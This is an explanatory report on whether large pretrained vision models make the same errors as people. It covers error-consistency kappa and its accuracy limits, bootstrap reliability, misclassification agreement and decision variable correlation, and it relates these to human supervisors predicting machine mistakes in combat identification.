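# Do large pretrained vision models make the same mistakes as people, and would that make errors in combat identification easier to predict?

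## What does it mean for a machine and a person to make the same mistakes?

Research on error alignment compares how people and image-recognition models fail. Experimenters show both the same pictures, record which ones each gets wrong, and test whether the errors overlap more than expected by chance. This comparison became more important once models began to match people's scores on standard recognition tests, because a model and a person can score the same but make very different mistakes.

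Suppose two observers look at the same 100 photographs and each names the object correctly in 90. The first observer's ten errors are all on photographs taken at dusk, while the second's are all on photographs that show the object from behind, and they never get the same photograph wrong. The observers are equally accurate, but knowing which photographs the first gets wrong would not help someone predict the second's errors.

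*Raw agreement*, the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong, is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes. The two observers here are both right on 80 of the 100 photographs and never both wrong, so their raw agreement is 80%. This is close to the 82% expected from two observers with 90% accuracy whose errors fell at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that two observers with 95% accuracy agree on at least 90% of images even if they never share an error. According to *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), raw agreement mostly restates accuracy.

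### Three levels of likeness

In the loosest sense, a person and a machine make the same mistakes when they make the same number of them, which is all that accuracy measures.

A stricter requirement is that the machine and the person err on the same images. *Error consistency* measures how much two observers agree on which images they get right and wrong, corrected for chance agreement. The score, Cohen's kappa, is 0 at chance and 1 at complete agreement. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced the measure for comparing people with neural networks in *Beyond accuracy*, reasoning that two observers who work in the same way should find the same images hard.

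The strictest criterion is that both give the same wrong label. If a person labels a blurred photograph of a bear "dog" and a model labels it "oven", both are wrong, but few people would say that they made the same mistake. *Misclassification agreement* measures how often two observers choose the same wrong label, corrected for chance, counting only images that both get wrong. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) motivates this measure with the example of students in an exam, whose shared wrong answers may reveal more about how they reached their decisions than their marks do.

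People and models can fail on the same images without giving them the same wrong labels. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) found that, on low-contrast pictures, people and models could agree quite well about which pictures were recognisable but still differ on what they took the unrecognisable ones to be.

### Predicting single answers

The idea of comparing observers one picture at a time comes from psychophysics and is older than modern computer vision. Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how physical stimuli, such as the loudness of a tone or the contrast of an image, relate to what people perceive. Psychophysicists typically collect many simple judgements under tightly controlled conditions and then average them.

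In a 1964 paper on the consistency of auditory detection judgements, David Green argued for what he called "molecular psychophysics", which aims to predict a person's response on a single trial. He contrasted this with the "molar" approach of predicting pooled results, which he thought discarded too much information. Green also expected accuracy to stop being a good way to judge models of perception once they became advanced enough. Geirhos and colleagues took up the argument in 2020 because vision models had reached about that point.

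Some pooled measures keep a good deal of detail but don't show which individual images an observer got wrong, which is what matters here. A confusion matrix, for instance, is a table of how often an observer mistakes each category for each other category. Two observers who each call five cats "dog" have the same entry in that table, whether or not they mislabeled the same five cats.

### The standard experiment

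*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) details the procedure behind much of the laboratory evidence. A volunteer sits in a dark room with their chin on a rest. A small square appears in the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, followed by a picture for 200 milliseconds and a patch of visual noise, called a mask, for another 200. Then 16 icons appear for 1.5 seconds, and the volunteer clicks the one that best fits the picture, guessing if necessary. The icons stand for airplane, bicycle, boat, car, truck, bear, bird, cat, dog, elephant, bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven. Trials without a click, about 2% of the total, count as errors. A full experiment has roughly 1,100 to 1,300 trials and takes about 45 minutes, not counting breaks.

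The short exposure and the mask are meant to make the comparison fair. The networks in the original comparison passed an image through their layers once, from input to output, whereas the brain also sends signals back from later stages of processing to earlier ones. Showing the image briefly and following it with noise limits that feedback as far as an experimenter can. The human data therefore describe how people perform at a glance. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that people might score higher with more time, and a person checking a machine's output at a screen may well have longer than 200 milliseconds.

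The experiments used only 16 categories because people usually name objects less specifically than the models' training labels do. The models in the early experiments had learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 fine-grained labels, over a hundred of them dog breeds. Most people cannot name a hundred breeds and simply say "dog" when asked what is in the picture. The experimenters used WordNet, a database of how words relate to one another, to group 227 of the 1,000 labels under the 16 everyday names. The model is given the same pictures as the volunteers and assigns probabilities to its fine-grained labels, which a fixed rule converts into one of the 16 answers.

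The rule has changed since 2018, when the researchers added up the probabilities within each everyday category. Adding favors categories with many fine labels, because small probabilities for many different breeds can add up to a large one for "dog". In the 2020 and 2021 papers, the researchers averaged the probabilities within each category instead. Averaging is the correct calculation when all 16 categories are equally likely beforehand, as they are in a test with equal numbers of each.

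The second and more important change was that, for the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues showed identical pictures to several people. In 2018, different volunteers had seen different pictures, so their results could be used to compare accuracy but not to test whether two observers fail on the same pictures. The new data cover twelve kinds of altered image. Together with five further sets, the collection contains 85,120 trials from 90 volunteers, but only four to ten people saw any one set. Such small groups are normal in psychophysics, where researchers prefer many careful measurements of a few people to a few noisy measurements of many, but they mean that "people" in this literature often refers to a handful of volunteers.

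### Why the pictures are degraded

Nearly all of these experiments use altered or simplified images rather than clear photographs. In some sets, researchers blur the images, add noise, lower the contrast, rotate them or scramble their fine structure. Other sets consist of sketches, outlines, black silhouettes, photographs made to look like paintings, and *cue-conflict images*, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

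Comparing the mistakes of people and models requires enough mistakes to compare. People and standard networks both score around 96% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which leaves few. If two observers each classify 99% of 1,000 pictures correctly, they make ten errors apiece and by chance would share an average of 0.1, so two or three odd photographs could determine the result. At 70% accuracy, each makes 300 errors and by chance they would share about 90, so 150 shared errors would be hard to dismiss. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its error consistency with people necessarily approaches 0. A low score can therefore mean either that a model fails on different images from people or that it makes very few errors.

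Images with too much damage are as bad for comparing errors as images with too little, because someone who is guessing has no pattern of errors for a model to match. Guessing in a 16-way choice gives 6.25% accuracy on average. Geirhos and colleagues excluded every condition in which people averaged below 20% from their 2021 benchmark scores.

Researchers call degraded pictures like these *out-of-distribution images*, meaning that they differ systematically from the images a model was trained on. The term suits a network whose training set is known and consists of ordinary photographs, but it fits newer models less well. Training sets of hundreds of millions of web images probably include plenty of greyscale and low-contrast pictures, though few cue-conflict images, and outsiders often cannot inspect them to check.

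"Out of distribution" has no obvious meaning for people, since nobody has a list of everything a person has seen. Xu and colleagues suggest defining it by difficulty. They take people's accuracy on a degraded set, subtract their accuracy on undistorted pictures, and divide by the spread in accuracy on the undistorted ones (all on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 100%). Light blur and a very different distortion can then count as equally far from normal if they lower people's accuracy equally. This makes comparisons between distortions fairer, but an image that is easy for people and unfamiliar to a model would count as barely out of distribution. A supervisor might worry most about that kind of image.

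### The kinds of model

The older networks in this research learned only from ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs, each with one label from a fixed list. They can only output labels from that list. Most are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters and build up from local patterns to whole objects. ResNet-50 is a standard example.

A *large pretrained vision model* is trained on a very large general image collection, often from the web, before being used for a particular task. In the 2021 comparison, these collections ranged from 14 million to 940 million images. The size of the collection defines the category, which includes both convolutional networks much like the older ones and vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other.

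OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text. Models of this type learn to match pictures with their captions. To classify a picture, an experimenter writes a caption for each candidate category and takes the one the model scores as closest to the picture, so the categories can change without retraining.

Multimodal chat models, the kind behind assistants such as ChatGPT, accept a picture along with a written question and reply in words. An experimenter has to ask such a model to choose among the 16 categories, so the results may depend on how the request is worded. The term "vision-language model" covers both chat models and CLIP-type models. The vision-language models that Xu and colleagues tested were versions of CLIP and one other image-and-text model, BLIP, so their results may not hold for chat models.

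### The question for combat identification

*Combat identification* means deciding what a detected object is, and whether it is friendly, hostile, neutral or civilian, well enough to support a decision to engage. When a machine does some of this work, the *supervisor* is the person who approves, monitors or can stop its identification or the action based on it. A supervisor cannot recheck everything, so it would help a great deal to know in advance which cases the machine is likely to get wrong.

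Error alignment might help a supervisor predict a machine's mistakes. If the machine failed on the same images a person would, the supervisor might be able to look at an image, notice that it is hard, and trust the machine less. A supervisor who expects an error on a hazy image would still need to know whether the machine is more likely to mistake a bus for a troop carrier or a troop carrier for a bus. However, a person and a machine that find the same images hard may both get them wrong.

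Xu and colleagues write that a model with human-like errors is "more predictable and interpretable in deployment", but they did not test this. Their experiment measured whether the errors of models and people coincide, and no one in it tried to predict what a model would do. The laboratory task also differs greatly from combat identification. Its 16 categories include trucks, boats and airplanes, but the volunteers never had to decide which side a truck belonged to.

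### Necessary but not sufficient

Shared errors are interesting largely because they might reveal how a model works, but they are weaker evidence of this than they seem. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish a decision rule, the mapping from inputs to answers, from the strategy that produces it. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list through different steps but always return the same result, so nobody could tell them apart from their output. Similar errors are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. If a model's errors overlap with people's no more than chance predicts, that is strong evidence that the two work differently. If they overlap more than that, the strategies may be alike, or different strategies may happen to fail on the same inputs.

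People get tired and lose concentration, and they do not agree perfectly with one another even on the same images. A model's error consistency with people should therefore be compared with the error consistency of people with one another, called the *human-to-human ceiling*, rather than with a perfect score of 1.

Different strategies could lead to the same answers because shape and texture go together in most photographs. An elephant's shape, for example, comes with elephant skin. Xu and colleagues suggest this is one reason convolutional networks, which rely on texture, made fairly human-like errors on mildly degraded pictures. The resemblance largely disappeared on heavily degraded ones.

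Strategy matters to a supervisor as well as to scientists, unless the machine's errors match a person's in every condition it will meet. Someone who had learned on clear days that the machine makes the mistakes they would make could easily expect the same in smoke or darkness. But if the match came from two different strategies that happened to agree in good light, there would be no reason for it to hold there.

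## How is agreement in errors measured, and how reliable is the measure?

Error consistency depends on the accuracy of each observer and how often the two agree. Suppose a person and a model label the same 1,000 images. The person gets 750 right and the model 850. They are both right on 680 and both wrong on 80.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 680 | 70 | 750 |
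| Person wrong | 170 | 80 | 250 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is (680 + 80) / 1,000, or 0.76. To judge that number we need to know how often the two would agree if their errors had nothing to do with each other. Call their accuracies p₁ and p₂. Independent observers are both right with probability p₁ × p₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂), so:

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.675

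Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be beyond chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.76 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675) ≈ 0.26

The pair's agreement is about a quarter of the way from chance to complete agreement. Kappa would be negative if they had agreed less often than independent observers would.

The table also shows how much a kappa of 0.26 would help someone predict the model's errors. Two independent observers with these accuracies would share 37 or 38 errors on average, but the person and the model share 80. The model is wrong on 32% of the images that the person gets wrong and only 9% of those that the person gets right, so the person's errors do help predict the model's. But 70 of the model's 150 errors are on images that the person gets right, so the person's errors give no warning of them.

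### Limits set by accuracy

Kappa can reach 1 only if the two observers are equally accurate. In this example the person makes 250 errors and the model 150, so they must differ on at least 100 images. The highest possible raw agreement is therefore 1 − |p₁ − p₂| = 0.9, which gives a kappa of (0.9 − 0.675) / 0.325, or about 0.69. The lowest is |p₁ + p₂ − 1| = 0.6, which gives a kappa of about −0.23.

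*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) derives a ceiling on kappa that depends only on the difference in accuracy between the two observers. If the accuracies differ by d, kappa cannot exceed (1 − d)² / (1 + d²). This gives 0.80 for a difference of 10 percentage points, 0.45 for 30 points and 0.12 for 60. Kappa can reach these values only when the two accuracies are equally far above and below 50%. The ceiling is lower when both observers are fairly accurate, so in the worked example it is 0.69 rather than 0.80.

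Differences of 60 points sound extreme, but the early comparisons included some. Geirhos and colleagues published the accuracy of every volunteer and network in their 2020 study. The table gives the highest possible kappa between the volunteers and ResNet-50, worked out from both accuracies as in the example above:

| Pictures | People's average accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible kappa |
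|---|---|---|---|
| Line drawings | 87% | 14% | 0.05 |
| Cue-conflict images (shape counts as the right answer) | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 54% | 0.55 |

The 2020 study found almost no consistency between people and networks on line drawings and cue-conflict images, and noticeably more on silhouettes. The ceiling, which is the highest kappa that two accuracies allow, was also higher on silhouettes. On cue-conflict images, ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.068 with people, while people had 0.331 with one another. The network's score is much lower than 0.331, but it is more than half of its ceiling, if the score and the ceiling count answers the same way. Two volunteers with 89% and 93% accuracy on the line drawings could have reached 0.76.

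Unequal accuracy can't fully explain the gap in consistency. Geirhos and colleagues found a large gap even on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where people and networks were about equally accurate. But that comparison is weak evidence by itself because it rested on two volunteers and few errors. The researchers also acknowledge in their appendix that kappa "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it".

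The measure stops working when an observer's accuracy is at an extreme. Suppose the model gets all 1,000 images right and the person still gets 750. They agree on 750 images, and chance agreement is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0, which is also 0.75. Kappa is therefore 0, and it would be 0 for any person who made at least one error. If neither observer makes an error, observed and chance agreement are both 1, and kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

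A machine that was never wrong would score 0 for agreement in errors, but a supervisor would still welcome it. The two goals therefore conflict when someone tunes a model for both accuracy and human-like errors.

### Kappa as a probability of copying

It is hard to say what a kappa of 0.26 amounts to, since it has no natural unit. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer an interpretation. Imagine that on each image the second observer copies the first observer's result, right or wrong, with some fixed probability c, and otherwise answers independently. If both have the same accuracy, they agree on all the copied images and at the chance rate on the rest:

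observed agreement = c + (1 − c) × chance

Putting this into the formula for kappa gives c. If two observers are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.3 is therefore the agreement we would see if one copied the other on 30% of the images. The observers don't actually copy each other, but this is a way to interpret the number.

When accuracies differ, kappa mixes the amount of copying with the mismatch in accuracy. Klein and colleagues show that it equals c multiplied by a correction factor:

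factor = [1 − (p₁² + (1 − p₁)²)] / [1 − (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))]

Here p₁ is the accuracy of the observer whose results the other copies. In the worked example, if the model copies the person, the factor is 0.375 / 0.325, or about 1.15, and the copying probability is about 0.23. If the person copies the model, the factor is about 0.78 and the probability is 0.33. The copying probability calculated from the same 1,000 images therefore depends on which observer we treat as the source.

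The factor equals 1 when the source is right half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend that experiments comparing several models with people use a task hard enough that people get half the images right. Kappa then equals the copying probability, whatever each model's accuracy.

This makes the score easier to interpret but doesn't raise its maximum. If people are right on 50% of images and a model on 90%, the model can share at most a fifth of people's errors. Kappa then cannot exceed 0.2, so a very accurate model would still look unlike people even if they made every error it made.

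### How many images are enough?

Kappa is also noisy, especially when errors are few. Suppose two observers each get 95 of 100 images right. Kappa is −0.05 if they share none of their five errors, 0.16 if they share one, and 0.37 if they share two.

Geirhos and colleagues simulated the range of scores that independent observers would produce. This range helps to show whether a kappa differs from zero, but not how precisely the experiment measured it. Klein and colleagues estimate the precision by bootstrapping. From an experiment with 1,000 images, they draw 1,000 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They recalculate kappa on the new sample, repeat the process many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

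They also used the copying model to simulate experiments of different sizes. With a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, roughly as wide as the gap between people and machines in the 2021 comparison of 52 models. For observers of a given accuracy, a true kappa of 0.5 gives roughly the widest intervals. Individual conditions in the 2021 data contained only 160 to 640 images.

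In the worked example, the 95% interval is about 0.19 to 0.33, using a standard large-sample approximation. With the same proportions from only 160 images, it would be about 0.09 to 0.43. The smaller experiment would show that the person and the model share more errors than chance predicts, but how many more would remain very uncertain.

When accurate observers take a small test, the resampled kappas also tend to be too low. Some resampled sets contain no errors by one of the observers, and each of those sets gives a kappa of 0, however alike the two observers really are.

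Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. The 75% target matches usual practice in psychophysics, where volunteers lose motivation if a task is too hard, but it is slightly at odds with their advice to aim for 50% among people. Experimenters who choose 75% still need the correction factor when the models differ in accuracy.

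A combat identification system good enough to field would presumably be right much more than 75% of the time in ordinary conditions. An evaluator would therefore need a very large or deliberately difficult test set to measure its error consistency with people, and results from a difficult set might not apply to ordinary use.

### Rechecking the published rankings

Klein and colleagues tested how much of two well-known rankings was noise. One was the 2021 comparison of 52 models, whose images and human data now form a public benchmark called model-vs-human. To score a model on this benchmark, researchers calculate its kappa with each volunteer on each condition, then average over volunteers, over the strengths of each distortion, and finally over the 17 kinds of altered image. They carried the bootstrap through the entire calculation.

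People were more consistent with one another than any model was with them, and the gap was larger than sampling noise could explain. The differences among the models were much less certain, because each model's interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it.

They also used Kendall's tau to check how much the ranking changed under resampling. For two rankings of the same models, tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The average tau between the original ranking and 10,000 resampled ones was 0.88. Since the two shares add up to 1, about 94% of pairs keep their order and 6% swap. The 52 models form 1,326 pairs, so about 80 would swap in a typical resample. Klein and colleagues mistakenly read the 0.88 as an 88% chance that a pair keeps its order.

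The broad ranking is therefore more stable than the paper suggests. The data support the conclusion that models near the top make more human-like errors on this benchmark than models near the bottom, but they don't show that the model in eighth place is more human-like than the one in ninth.

Scores for any single kind of image are less reliable than the overall average. The intervals were wide for phase-scrambled pictures, in which the experimenters disrupt the arrangement of an image's fine and coarse patterns. The models' ranking also varied across the 17 kinds of image, so an overall ranking may depend partly on which distortions the experimenters included.

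The other ranking was Brain-Score, a public benchmark that rates networks by how closely they resemble the brain. One of its components uses the same human data and divides each model's kappa by the human-to-human ceiling. Brain-Score does not store the models' answers to individual images, so Klein and colleagues undid the division to recover each kappa and simulated answers with the copying model. They had to assume an accuracy for each model and chose the middle of the range its kappa allowed. Among the top 30 models, a CLIP-type model came first, but any of the top ten could have been second. The intervals for Brain-Score are rougher than those for model-vs-human because they depend on the assumed accuracies.

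The bootstrap, which accounts only for sampling noise, shows that the gap between people and models would probably reappear with another sample of similar images, but unequal accuracy could still be causing part of it. People tend to be about equally accurate, so their ceiling is high, while many models in the 2021 data were much less accurate than the volunteers on the same pictures. Klein and colleagues considered dropping the conditions with the worst mismatches but decided against it because the models would then be scored on different sets of conditions, and their scores would no longer be comparable.

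The procedure as they describe it also resamples images but not volunteers. Each set has so few volunteers that the intervals may understate how much the human results would change with other volunteers.

### Comparing the wrong answers

*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* introduced misclassification agreement, which applies kappa to the wrong labels themselves. In the worked example, it would use only the 80 images that both observers get wrong. If the observers choose the same wrong label on 32 of them, observed agreement is 0.4. The chance level is the sum, over all labels, of the label's share of the first observer's answers on these images times its share of the second observer's. If both spread their answers evenly over 16 labels, the chance level is 1/16, or 0.0625, and misclassification agreement is (0.4 − 0.0625) / (1 − 0.0625) = 0.36. If both often answered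 "dog" when unsure, the chance level would be higher, so the same observed agreement would give a lower score.

The chance level is calculated across images of all true categories together, so the score partly reflects general tendencies. Two observers who both tend to mistake bears for dogs will agree on many images of bears, even if nothing in the particular images leads them to the same answer. This may not be a problem for a supervisor, who can still use the knowledge that the machine tends to mistake bears for dogs.

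*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* compared error consistency with misclassification agreement for every pair of observers on 14 sets of images from the 2021 benchmark. Many pairs scored high on one measure and low on the other. Those with high error consistency and low misclassification agreement came mostly from badly degraded sets on which both observers had low accuracy. The paper argues that the high consistency there may not reflect a shared strategy, because such sets may contain few images that only one observer could recognise. The opposite pattern appeared mainly where both observers were accurate and made few errors on the same images.

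Error consistency therefore needs particular care when accuracy is low, and misclassification agreement needs it when accuracy is high. Two observers with 95% accuracy and unrelated errors would both be wrong on only two or three of 1,000 images, far too few to compare their wrong labels. Xu and colleagues treat misclassification agreement as less informative on undistorted and lightly distorted pictures. Guessing can also distort misclassification agreement. On photographs made to look like paintings, people agreed with one another on wrong labels less than most pairs of models did, although error consistency showed no such pattern.

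CAPA, a related measure for language models, also compares the answers themselves and adjusts the chance level for accuracy.

*Class-level error divergence* compares errors by category instead of by image. For each true category, it converts each observer's wrong labels into proportions, such as the shares of misidentified bears labelled "dog", "cat" and so on. Adding 0.5 to every count first prevents any proportion from being zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence then measures how far apart the two observers' proportions are. It is 0 when they are identical and grows as they overlap less. The final score is the sum over categories, weighted by the number of errors in each. A companion score, class-level error similarity, is 1 / (1 + divergence), so a higher score means the errors are more alike.

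A researcher can calculate the divergence from confusion matrices alone, including those in old papers, so the two observers need not have seen the same images. The researcher could calculate it even if the test images were secret.

Xu and colleagues used this flexibility to compare people's errors across distortions. Pictures of similar difficulty produced similar confusions, and difficulty mattered more than the kind of distortion. Within-group and between-group divergence differed by about 0.6 standard deviations when they grouped conditions by difficulty, compared with 0.16 when they grouped them by distortion type.

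Part of this result may be an artefact. The weights in the published definition are raw error counts, so a larger test set or a higher error rate gives a larger divergence even when the pattern of confusions stays the same. When errors are rare, the added 0.5s dominate the proportions and make any two observers look alike. Xu and colleagues caution that some of the similarity among the easier conditions may come from having so few errors.

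### Looking behind the answers

All of these measures use observers' answers. Qian and colleagues instead compare the internal quantities behind the answers, using an idea from signal detection theory. An observer choosing between "cat" and "dog" has an internal measure of how doglike an image seems, called the decision variable, and answers "dog" when it passes a threshold. Two observers might order every image identically from most catlike to most doglike but set different thresholds. They would then make different errors, and kappa would be below 1. Their *decision variable correlation* would still be perfect, because it compares the orderings and ignores the thresholds.

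To calculate this measure, Qian and colleagues take the activity in a network's last layer before the output, or recordings from a monkey's brain, and reduce it to 25 dimensions. For each pair of categories, they find the direction that best separates the two. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable. They then correlate the decision variables of two observers, which can be networks or monkeys, across the images within each category and average the results. Finally, they correct for noise by splitting the neurons or network units into halves and checking how well the halves agree.

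Their main data came from two macaques that viewed 3,200 images of eight kinds of object while researchers recorded from 100 neurons in each animal, in two visual areas. The correlation between the monkeys was 0.57. The correlation between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet averaged 0.29, and more accurate networks resembled the monkeys less. For networks trained on larger collections, the average was 0.24. In a check with a monkey from another dataset, resemblance also declined as network accuracy rose.

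Qian and colleagues also reanalysed the line-drawing data behind the 2020 study and concluded that the low kappa between people and networks is "at least partially due to" their very different accuracies. They also questioned the study's finding that networks are more consistent with one another than people are. On line drawings, averaging a network's probabilities within each everyday category made the networks heavily favour certain answers, and sharing such a bias raises kappa. When Qian and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on each network's internal activity, accuracy rose, the bias shrank and the networks' consistency with one another fell considerably. However, these classifiers were trained on some of the line drawings and the original networks were not, so the two results aren't fully comparable.

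Decision variable correlation avoids the accuracy problem but is hard to apply to people. Researchers rarely have recordings from individual neurons in the human brain, and the older method for estimating the correlation from behaviour works only for choices between two options. Two or three monkeys passively viewing pictures are also a limited substitute for people, because the objects may not mean the same thing to them, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the correlation may even come from very simple properties of the pictures, since the monkeys' decision variables correlated with those computed from raw pixels, at 0.15 and 0.20.

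Decision variable correlation ignores thresholds, which could be a disadvantage for a supervisor. A machine might rank vehicles from least to most tank-like exactly as a person would, yet call far too many of them tanks. Its correlation with the person would be perfect, but the supervisor would have to deal with the false alarms. Kappa is affected by differences in thresholds, but it can't be used to separate them from other causes of disagreement.

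The dispute over accuracy matters most for large pretrained models. They usually do better than older networks on degraded pictures, which brings their accuracy closer to people's and raises the highest kappa they can reach. Qian and colleagues suggest that this could explain why these models' errors have appeared more human-like. A rise in kappa from older to newer models is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing the accuracies.

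## Do vision models trained on very large datasets make the mistakes people make?

Models trained on very large datasets share more errors with people than older networks do, but only on some kinds of image. The gain is clearest on sketches, silhouettes and other images that older networks recognised much less accurately than people did. On most others, more training data has made models more accurate without making their errors more human-like. A few recent chat models share as many errors with people as people share with each other, though only on one small set of silhouettes.

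### Networks trained only on ImageNet

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks with ten volunteers on 1,280 cue-conflict images, 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes. On all three sets, the networks were more consistent with one another than the volunteers were, even though the networks were less accurate. The networks were much less consistent with the volunteers than with one another, especially on the line drawings and cue-conflict images.

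On the line drawings, networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs were not more consistent with people. A more brain-like design didn't help either. CORnet-S is a recurrent network, meaning it passes signals through some of its layers repeatedly. Other researchers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects, but its errors were much like those of ResNet-50.

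Unequal accuracy and a shared bias towards certain answers may explain part of this pattern. All the networks were trained only on ImageNet, so the results could not show the effect of a larger or more varied training set.

### Larger training sets

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared the mistakes of 52 models with those of people on 17 kinds of altered image. Twenty-four models were standard ImageNet networks, eight had learned from images without labels, and five had trained on images altered to fool them (adversarial training). The others included vision transformers, CLIP and convolutional networks trained on up to 940 million images.

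Larger training sets improved accuracy more than anything else. The best models matched or beat the volunteers on most kinds of altered image, and Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, beat them by a wide margin overall. Training without labels made little difference, and adversarial training made models less accurate on randomly damaged images.

The errors changed less. Across all 17 sets, the models with the most training data came close to people in raw agreement, but their error consistency with people remained well below the human-to-human ceiling. This average combines two very different patterns:

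| | Five sets | Twelve sets |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of image | Sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images, blurred images | Painting-like images, greyscale, low contrast, fine detail only, scrambled phase, equalised power, false colours, rotation, uniform noise, three "eidolon" distortions that scramble local structure |
| Who was more accurate? | People | The best models |
| Did more accurate models make more human-like errors? | Yes, almost without exception | No |

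The models made the most progress on sketches, where CLIP's errors were more consistent with people's than with those of standard networks. The same was true of SWSL, a pair of convolutional networks trained on 940 million images. Geirhos and colleagues had not seen this in any earlier model.

Accuracy limits the values kappa can take, which could explain part of this split. On the five sets where people were more accurate than the models, the highest possible kappa rose with a model's accuracy. Once a model is more accurate than people, further improvement lowers that maximum. If people get 70% right, for example, it falls from 1 to 0.41 as a model improves from 70% to 90%.

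But a higher limit only makes shared errors possible, and CLIP and SWSL did share many of people's errors on sketches. The low scores on the other twelve sets are harder to interpret. The models may use different strategies from people, or they may be too accurate to share many human errors whatever their strategy.

The amount of training data cannot be the whole explanation. Noisy Student and CLIP were trained on collections of similar size, 300 million and 400 million images, but Noisy Student had poor error consistency with people while CLIP had some of the best. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that CLIP's labels made the difference, since about 6% of ImageNet's are wrong. They had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, but it performed no better on altered images than an ordinary ResNet-50. CLIP's method of matching images to captions wasn't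 enough either, because a ResNet-50 trained that way did very badly on altered images. The method seemed to help only in combination with a vision transformer.

Geirhos and colleagues also suggested why models make such similar errors. A photograph collection contains shortcuts, which are patterns that happen to go with the right label, such as a typical background. Models trained on the same collection may pick up the same shortcuts, whatever their design. If so, two copies of one network trained on different collections should share fewer errors than two different networks trained on the same collection, and the researchers found evidence of this. People don't learn to recognize objects from ImageNet, so there is no reason to expect them to share its shortcuts.

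### Pictures that are new even to web-trained models

A model's success on blurred or noisy images says little about how it handles the unfamiliar if it has already seen plenty of them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, for the standard distortions and easily found examples of them. They then designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web:

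- **Mosaic:** small tiles, each a different photograph of a similar colour, replace the picture.
- **Glitched:** strips of the picture shift sideways and the colour channels separate.
- **Vertical lines:** short, bent line segments replace the picture but keep its colours.
- **Luminance checkerboard:** neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker.
- **Geometric shapes:** overlapping circles, squares and stars cover the picture.
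- **Stickers:** small patches of other photographs cover the picture.

Each distortion has five strengths, and the full set contains more than 130,000 images in 16 categories. As a check, the researchers used a CLIP-type model to measure how much each test set differs from LAION. The new images scored about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C, the standard set of blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs.

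Nineteen students then classified 600 images each. They saw every picture for 2.5 seconds and earned a bonus for high accuracy. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the five strengths, with EVA-G, a large vision transformer, and two chat models from 2024 for comparison:

| | All | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
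| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 |

EVA-G was about as accurate as the average person on mosaics and glitched pictures, but far more accurate when something covered the object or changed its brightness. Some models classified pictures correctly even at the strongest sticker setting, which hides about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues think these models used the background visible between the stickers. A model that identifies a boat by the water around it would misclassify a boat in a car park, a mistake few people would make.

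Error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the main text, but from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the chart's caption. Li and colleagues say older models had covered much the same range on the 2021 images. They conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like, and that a better score now indicates a less human-like model.

The accuracy results support this better than the kappas do. On the luminance checkerboard, EVA-G's accuracy was so far above the average person's that their kappa could not have exceeded about 0.06, however similar their strategies. The researchers also seem to have calculated kappa over easy and hard images together, which can raise it. If two observers each got 95% of the easy half of a test right and 20% of the hard half, with unrelated errors within each half, their kappa over the whole test would be 0.58,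 only because both do worse on the hard half. The 2021 benchmark avoids this by calculating kappa separately for each strength of distortion, so the two ranges may not be comparable.

Only one person saw each picture, so human-to-human agreement can't be measured either. A kappa of 0.4 might be far below the agreement between two people or quite close to it.

### Mild and severe distortion

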